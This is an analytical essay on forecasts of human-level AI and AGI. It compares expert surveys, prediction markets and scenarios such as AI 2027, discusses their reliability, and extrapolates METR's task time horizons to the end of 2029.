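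The table lists the dated forecasts. Each percentage at the top is the chance that the event will have happened by the year given. The Walsh, Gruetzemacher and GovAI surveys each used its own definition, and AI Impacts groups these definitions under human-level AI.

| Date | Who answered | Answers (response rate) | Event | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI: authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2025 | | 2061 | |
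| 2016 | ESPAI | Part of the same sample | FAOL | | | After 2121 | |
| 2017 | Walsh: AI experts | 200 | Human-level AI | 2035 | | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2017 | Walsh: robotics experts | 101 | Human-level AI | 2033 | | 2065 | 2118 |
| 2017 | Walsh: non-experts | 548 | Human-level AI | 2026 | | 2039 | 2060 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher: people from three AI conferences | 164 | Human-level AI | 2046 | | 2074 | 2117 |
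| 2019 | GovAI: authors at two conferences | 296 (20%) | Human-level AI | 2039 | | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | ESPAI: authors at two conferences | 738 (17%), 461 on this question | HLMI | 2029 | | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | Part of the same sample | FAOL | | | 2164 | |
| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 33 | AGI, Metaculus definition | | 2048 | | |
| 2023 | Samotsvety forecasters | | AGI, Metaculus definition | | About 2029 | | |
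| Oct 2023 | ESPAI: authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%), 1,714 on this question | HLMI | 2027 | Early 2030s | 2047 | 2186 |
| Oct 2023 | ESPAI | 774 of the same sample | FAOL | 2037 | | 2116 | |
| 2025 | Entrants in a contest on AI progress | | HLMI, cognitive tasks only | | | 2030 | |
| Feb 2026 | Metaculus users | Nearly 2,000 | AGI, including robotics | | 2029 | 2033 | |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | | AGI, non-physical work, if it comes by 2100 | | 2039 | 2050 | |
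| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | | AGI, non-physical work, if it comes by 2100 | | | 2047 | |

### Has the consensus reached 2029?

Kurzweil describes expert opinion since 1999 as moving steadily towards his date of 2029. None of the groups in the table has a 50% date that early. The contest entrants come closest, with 2030, but they are among the least representative groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. Those estimates are later than Kurzweil's date but well before 2047, the estimate from the large survey it compares them with.

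Published researchers' forecasts moved towards Kurzweil's almost entirely in about a year, after ChatGPT, rather than steadily. In Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey, the most cited researchers put a 50% chance at 2050. ESPAI respondents gave 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. After a decade of rapid progress, the surveyed date was roughly the same as in 2013, though for a more demanding milestone.

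Even that jump changed the forecast for 2029 only slightly. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates puts the chance of HLMI by the end of 2029 at about 14% in the 2016 survey, 10% in 2022 and 14% in 2023. The respondents' estimates of the chance of HLMI in the 2030s and 2040s changed most. A similar line for the LEAP experts, starting from zero in the spring of 2026, gives only about 5% by the end of 2029, while Metaculus users had given 25% a few months before that spring. The two groups' definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold gap.

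A weaker version of Kurzweil's claim has better support. In 2018 Gruetzemacher's respondents considered even 2046 unlikely, whereas many forecasters today give 2029 a one-in-four chance. Kurzweil may mostly be thinking of the heads of AI companies, who have been predicting AGI within two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. They are experts, but their predictions don't represent the consensus among experts.

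The latest figures in the table date from May 2026, and some forecasters have moved a long way since then. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A survey of published researchers taken today would very likely give earlier dates than the 2023 survey, but its 50% date would have to move eighteen years earlier to reach 2029, five years more than it moved after ChatGPT.

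## How far the surveys and forecasters can be trusted

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) 69 years before they could do every job (FAOL), although doing every task would include doing every job. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, don't know what accounts for the gap.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues point to two differences in how they asked the questions. They told people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should make the date for tasks somewhat earlier. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had each person think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured such a job will probably give a later date than people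 who have only read the words "every task". Neither difference looks big enough to explain the 69-year gap.

They also estimated the date in a third way, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projecting that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, though a researcher's own area may be easier for AI than the hardest human job.

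The form of the question matters as well, since people who named years gave earlier dates than people who gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing:

| Event | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Longest period asked about |
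|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

In 2023, the typical researcher considered human-level AI by 2029 either a serious possibility or out of the question, depending on which version of the survey they received. People who named years for HLMI typically saw a 10% chance by 2028, while those who gave probabilities typically saw a 10% chance by 2033. When the question was about occupations, at least half of those who gave probabilities saw no chance by 2033.

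In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. A specialist in computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do everything. If so, a larger sample doesn't help much, because it gives a more precise average of answers that would have changed with different wording.

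The low response rate, 15% in 2023, is a separate problem. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare. This eases concern about bias from traits such as seniority, but it can't show whether people with unusual opinions about AGI were more likely to respond. Linear interpolation between the survey's HLMI dates gives about a 14% chance of HLMI by the end of 2029. The average for everyone invited would be about 6% if nonrespondents would have said 5% on average, and about 23% if they would have said 25%.

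### How the answers are combined

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. Some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski substituted curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

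The choice of average had a much larger effect. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2029 at 0%, 0%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the mean is about 11% and the median is 1%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a minority with early dates can raise the forecast for the next few years well above what the typical respondent believes. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful forecast, because a few people entered enormous numbers, which made the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL 784,000 years.

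Statisticians sometimes take the geometric mean of the odds instead. This gives more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance, which barely affects an ordinary mean. For example, combining a 10% forecast with a 1% forecast gives 3.2%, and combining it with a 0.1% forecast gives 1.0%, while the ordinary means are 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, and many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%.

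Adamczewski chose the median and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Under the original method, the 20% date for HLMI alone was 2031. He had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement and very low confidence in the median, so his dates are better read as showing how much reasonable choices can change the result than as a correction. He also found that only half of the respondents' curves put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

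People who quote the survey mostly give its earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

### What LEAP's panelists were forecasting

LEAP's panelists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite when it will exist. This wording lets the Forecasting Research Institute settle the forecast without judging whether a machine qualifies. But AGI could exist for some time before most panelists agree that it does. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody will test a machine in all of them, so panelists would have to rely on its reputation and their own experience. They could also agree too early out of enthusiasm. A delay of a year or two would hardly matter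 to a forecast of 2050, but it could decide whether AGI counts as arriving by 2029. Panelists are also mostly forecasting a vote that may never take place, because LEAP is due to run only until 2028.

The institute made a mistake in its own report on an earlier LEAP question of this kind. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that reality most resembled a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

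In November 2025, readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate for mayor to get 23% of the vote probably thinks the candidate has almost no chance of winning. The readers also objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true, since the world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one. The institute changed the wording in its report and announcement. The 23% therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2030.

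The 2026 question about AGI did ask for a probability. But the 20% chance by 2039 that comes from multiplying its two medians, 80% and 25%, is only approximate, because the medians may belong to different people. Take an invented panel of three:

| Expert | AGI by 2100 | By 2039, if it comes by 2100 | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
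| Median | 80% | 25% | 8% |

Multiplying the medians gives 20% here too, but the median expert's overall forecast is only 8%. Multiplying medians would be right if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. The proper method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

Even a correct median would not show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel's first forecasts, found that each of these accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts.

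### Forecasts that have come due

Early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", which is close to the modern definition of HLMI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), part of the same online register that misdates Kurzweil's forecast, lists similar failures. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010, and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

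The register collects only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so nobody can work out a success rate from it. It also has no category for forecasts that something would take much longer than it did, such as fifty years instead of five.

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. But volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of the 2009 forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to be true or mostly true, and the book's forecasts for 2019 did worse. Much of the gap between his score and theirs comes from how generously graders treat devices that existed but that few people used. Most of these forecasts were about gadgets and their adoption, so even an 86% success rate would be weak evidence about when machines will match human thinking.

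ESPAI has a more systematic record, because AI Impacts has asked about the same milestones several times. Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023. The forecasts from 2016 looked excellent, as six milestones arrived before the median predicted date and six after. Researchers had named the right year, 2023, for AI writing a good high-school history essay. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

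The 2022 forecasts were far worse. Nine milestones came early, eight of them when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. With 32 milestones, about three such surprises would be normal. None came late, but none could have by the time Alexander was writing, since the earliest median date on the list was 2024. Some of the milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

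Alexander thinks the researchers may have used similar numbers in both surveys, giving a few years for anything that sounded easy and about fifty for anything that sounded very hard. Over the six years between surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. Forecasts made this way look accurate only while the field happens to progress at the assumed pace, and they look foolish once it speeds up. The researchers also predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

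Metaculus users have done better than chance on short-term questions about AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, that compared the users' forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar things had happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. But the median AGI forecast on the easier of the site's two main questions fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, rose again for no clear reason, and then dropped sharply in the spring of 2022.

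### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Todd, who writes about AI timelines, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026 he assessed how well forecasters had predicted the previous eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. So had Todd, who forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

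The table compares some recent forecasts with the results. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, Cybench on security-competition tasks, OSWorld on simple computer jobs, and LiveCodeBench Pro on competitive programming problems. The contest is the one run for 2025, and Epoch AI analysed its 421 entrants. The time horizon, measured by the testing organisation METR, is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

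| Forecaster | Measure and deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entrants | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Contest entrants | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Contest entrants | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Contest entrants | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Contest entrants | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
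| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

LEAP's experts made their time-horizon forecast between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest measured horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened, but METR published the three-hour result before it closed.

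Forecasters did worst on mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the date ESPAI's respondents had given for a problem of that difficulty. LEAP's experts were closer in 2025, when they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even in June 2026, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though the question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted this, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

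Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. After an advance has raised a score from 2% to 4%, a later advance of the same size may raise it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting about 12%.

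The contest entrants don't fully fit Todd's verdict that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath and too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Most of them worked in AI and already had high expectations. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

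Company leaders erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. The only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Among the four that failed, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years.

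Five predictions chosen because they were attention-grabbing are a poor sample, and judging them by a strict deadline counts a three-month delay the same as a thirty-year one. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, AGI that a leader today says is two years away would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. There is no evidence that it does, because none of their AGI forecasts has come true yet.

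### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over coding, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its many dated predictions make it unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, meaning that a change the scenario expected within a year was about two-thirds complete after a year.

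The individual results behind this average vary widely. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but its valuation was well behind. Progress in coding time horizons was on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's model, but a third too slow compared with the originally published graph, which contained an error.

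By August the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). New data explain some of the rise, but the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of its clearest misses. The group also concedes in the update that the scenario seems to have been wrong about China, where it has the government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

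These forecasters graded their own predictions, and they chose which measures to include and how to average them. But they published the predictions in advance, and few others have made so many specific claims that could be proved wrong. A scenario that seemed extreme in early 2025 has turned out closer to events than most expert forecasts. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

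Their own forecast dates have changed much more than the scenario's score. In February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, both expected AI to surpass the best human researchers, a harder milestone, during 2027. The main cause was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues admit that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, so they can't be read as the overall chance that AGI will exist by a given date.

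### Does being slow on benchmarks mean being slow on AGI?

Experts who underestimated AI's gains in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics may also have set their dates for AGI too late. They may well have reasoned the same way about both, for example by assuming that a recent burst of progress would fade. A researcher who expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until 2054 presumably did not foresee the systems of 2026 when estimating a date for HLMI.

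But a forecast of AGI depends on how fast AI is improving and how much improvement is still needed, and benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first. Someone who sees models master a hard test but remain unable to replace the people who do the work it covers may reasonably conclude that the test measured less than it appeared to. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much they think benchmarks reveal.

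In the contest, entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on the year's questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. If accuracy about benchmarks went with correct views about AGI, one group would have done clearly better, and neither did. The evidence covers only one year, and nearly all the entrants expected HLMI by 2040, so it can't rule out that the greater scepticism of LEAP's experts goes with worse forecasting.

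Revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss than benchmark scores, because customers were paying for something useful. Even the contest's enthusiasts underestimated total revenue by almost half. But employment and economic growth have so far matched the cautious forecasts.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection to the latest forecast changes. He argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research gives people with later dates no reason to change their minds, because most of them think the obstacle lies elsewhere, for instance in collecting data from other kinds of work. He also thinks people respond more strongly to evidence in one direction than in the other.

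Alexander warned in 2023 against correcting experts' forecasts for any supposed bias. People who expect AGI soon accuse forecasters of clinging to the status quo, others accuse them of falling for hype, and each side has examples. The forecasters know about both dangers and have usually tried to allow for them. Alexander's advice seems too strict now that the errors on several measures have run mostly one way, but the size of any correction matters. If the probability rises in a straight line, the LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If AI were improving twice as fast as they assumed and they were right about everything else, the chance would be about 11% by the end of 2029 and would reach 20% in early 2033 instead of at the end of 2039. For the chance by the end of 2029 to be anywhere near even, the experts would also have to be wrong about how much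 is left to do.

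## The case that human-level AI will come by 2029

People who expect human-level AI by the end of 2029 think most experts have overestimated how much is left to do. They argue mostly by extrapolation. The resources that go into AI have multiplied every year, AI has become more capable as those resources grew, and three more years of similar growth would take it past what people can do, at least at a computer. Many also expect AI to speed up AI research, but the case from the trends is fairly strong without that. Kurzweil made the first version of the argument in 1999.

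### Kurzweil's hardware argument

In the Barcelona talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every eighteen months. The trend continued with no visible break from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown almost as fast since 2023, at 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

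He also needed an estimate of how much computation the brain does. The 1999 book assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is the 20 million billion that he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by 2019. Any of the three inputs could be badly wrong, but if computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, even a large error changes the date fairly little. If the brain does a thousand times more than he thought, computers match it ten doublings, or about fifteen years, later.

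Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain failed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs tens of thousands of dollars and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching one brain would take about twenty of them by his estimate. But AI companies train their models in large data centres. The largest known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That equals about 75,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate, or 75 if his estimate was a thousand times too low.

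A fast computer still needs a program. A chess program from 1999 would play better chess if it had a whole data centre to run on, but it wouldn't learn to draft a contract. Kurzweil expected the program for human-level AI to come from copying the brain, which has not happened.

Language models provide a better answer than his. Their developers wrote a fairly short learning rule and designed a network, and training found the procedures for translating, programming and proving theorems. Nobody had to write those procedures, or even understand them. Training searches through possible settings of the network's weights, which takes computation, so more hardware did help to produce the software. In 2020 the leading model, GPT-3, got most four-digit additions wrong. In 2026 AI built with recognisably the same basic method solved a Millennium Prize problem.

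Still, people had to think of the network design, and of using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. More chips alone would not have produced either idea, and human-level AI by 2029 may depend on someone soon finding another that matters as much. The field has found such ideas quickly in recent years, so it is reasonable, though hardly safe, to assume that someone will.

### Computing power, efficiency and new kinds of training

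The computation that developers use to train leading language models has grown much faster than Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Among the top models, the total increase is about 10,000-fold. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this, since computation per dollar growing 49% a year increases elevenfold in six years. Most of the rest comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which, combined with the 49% gain from cheaper chips, gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the estimated total.

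Some of the next few years' hardware is already on the way. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2. But growth has slowed since the first rush after ChatGPT. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

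Researchers have also found ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about three times a year from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about four times a year.

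The argument assumes that these gains multiply, so five times more computation and three times more efficiency each year would raise effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for efficiency, 15-fold a year. Over three years, it would grow 3,375-fold. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, the three-year increase would be about 420-fold. At the full rate, effective compute would double half as many times by the end of 2029 as it did between GPT-3 and the systems of late 2026. Some people think that would be enough to reach human-level AI, given how much AI has improved since GPT-3.

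Reinforcement learning seems to have sped up progress further. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

Developers can also use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of hardware could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a company could run more agents on a problem or let each one work longer.

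This evidence shows that AI is improving quickly, but not how far it is from human level. Another three years at 14 points a year would add 42 points to Epoch AI's index, but nobody knows which score corresponds to a human accountant or engineer. To estimate when AI will reach human level, forecasters need a scale that also measures human performance.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of them use METR's time horizon as their scale. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

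METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

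Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR looks for runs in which the model cheated. To the results it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is much shorter. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. On this curve, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

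A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because agents tend to be several times faster than people on tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

The table gives some of the 50% time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, and one later result from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

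| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay under about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

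In November, METR published results from a new suite with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

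A blog post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had estimated the same tenfold growth but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers at first used little computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their total computation, it can't grow much faster than that total. METR's November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

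### Extending the trend to the end of 2029

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H* = 3.1 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours

The end of 2029 is 43 months after the end of May 2026. The table shows the formula's results at three rates, assuming a working year is 2,000 hours and a working month is a twelfth of that.

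| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2029 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 220 hours (five and a half working weeks) | October 2029 | November 2031 |
| 4 months | About 5,300 hours (over two and a half working years) | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3.6 months | About 12,200 hours (six working years) | February 2028 | March 2029 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the projected horizon by 24, and shortening it by another 10%, to 3.6 months, more than doubles the horizon again. The time needed to reach a given horizon changes less, because it is only proportional to the doubling time. Even with a seven-month doubling time, AI could do month-long software projects four times out of five before the end of 2029.

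This amounts to AGI only if two assumptions hold. A model that can handle a month-long software project must also be able to handle a month of other office work, and longer jobs must break up into pieces of about that length, with someone or something checking each piece. The second assumption is quite plausible, since managers already divide up work in roughly this way. If it is wrong, and AGI needs a horizon of a working year or more, the seven-month rate misses 2029 by almost two years.

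The trend could also accelerate. Someone who can run a one-year project probably doesn't need many new skills to run a two-year one, and an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on its horizon. METR (2026) called this a good argument in a January note on the measure's limitations. It added that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how sharply growth accelerates, and that there is little data on this. The same reasoning makes it hard to say which point on the chart would count as human level.

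### Objections to the time horizon

The recent measurements are shaky. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. According to Faisal, the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. Small decisions about the analysis also matter more now because the best models fail so few of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its modeling had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

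These errors probably don't account for the growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a starting point that is off by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date they reach any given length by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

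One statistical objection is that doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress just after GPT-4 less impressive than it looked on the chart. But it doesn't support predictions of a slowdown, because models have since made the harder increase at least as fast.

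The more serious doubts are about the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR points out in its January note that it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, for example whether the AI would do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or with none. METR also compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an employee who has known the code for years. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

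In November the author and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He found that 80% horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

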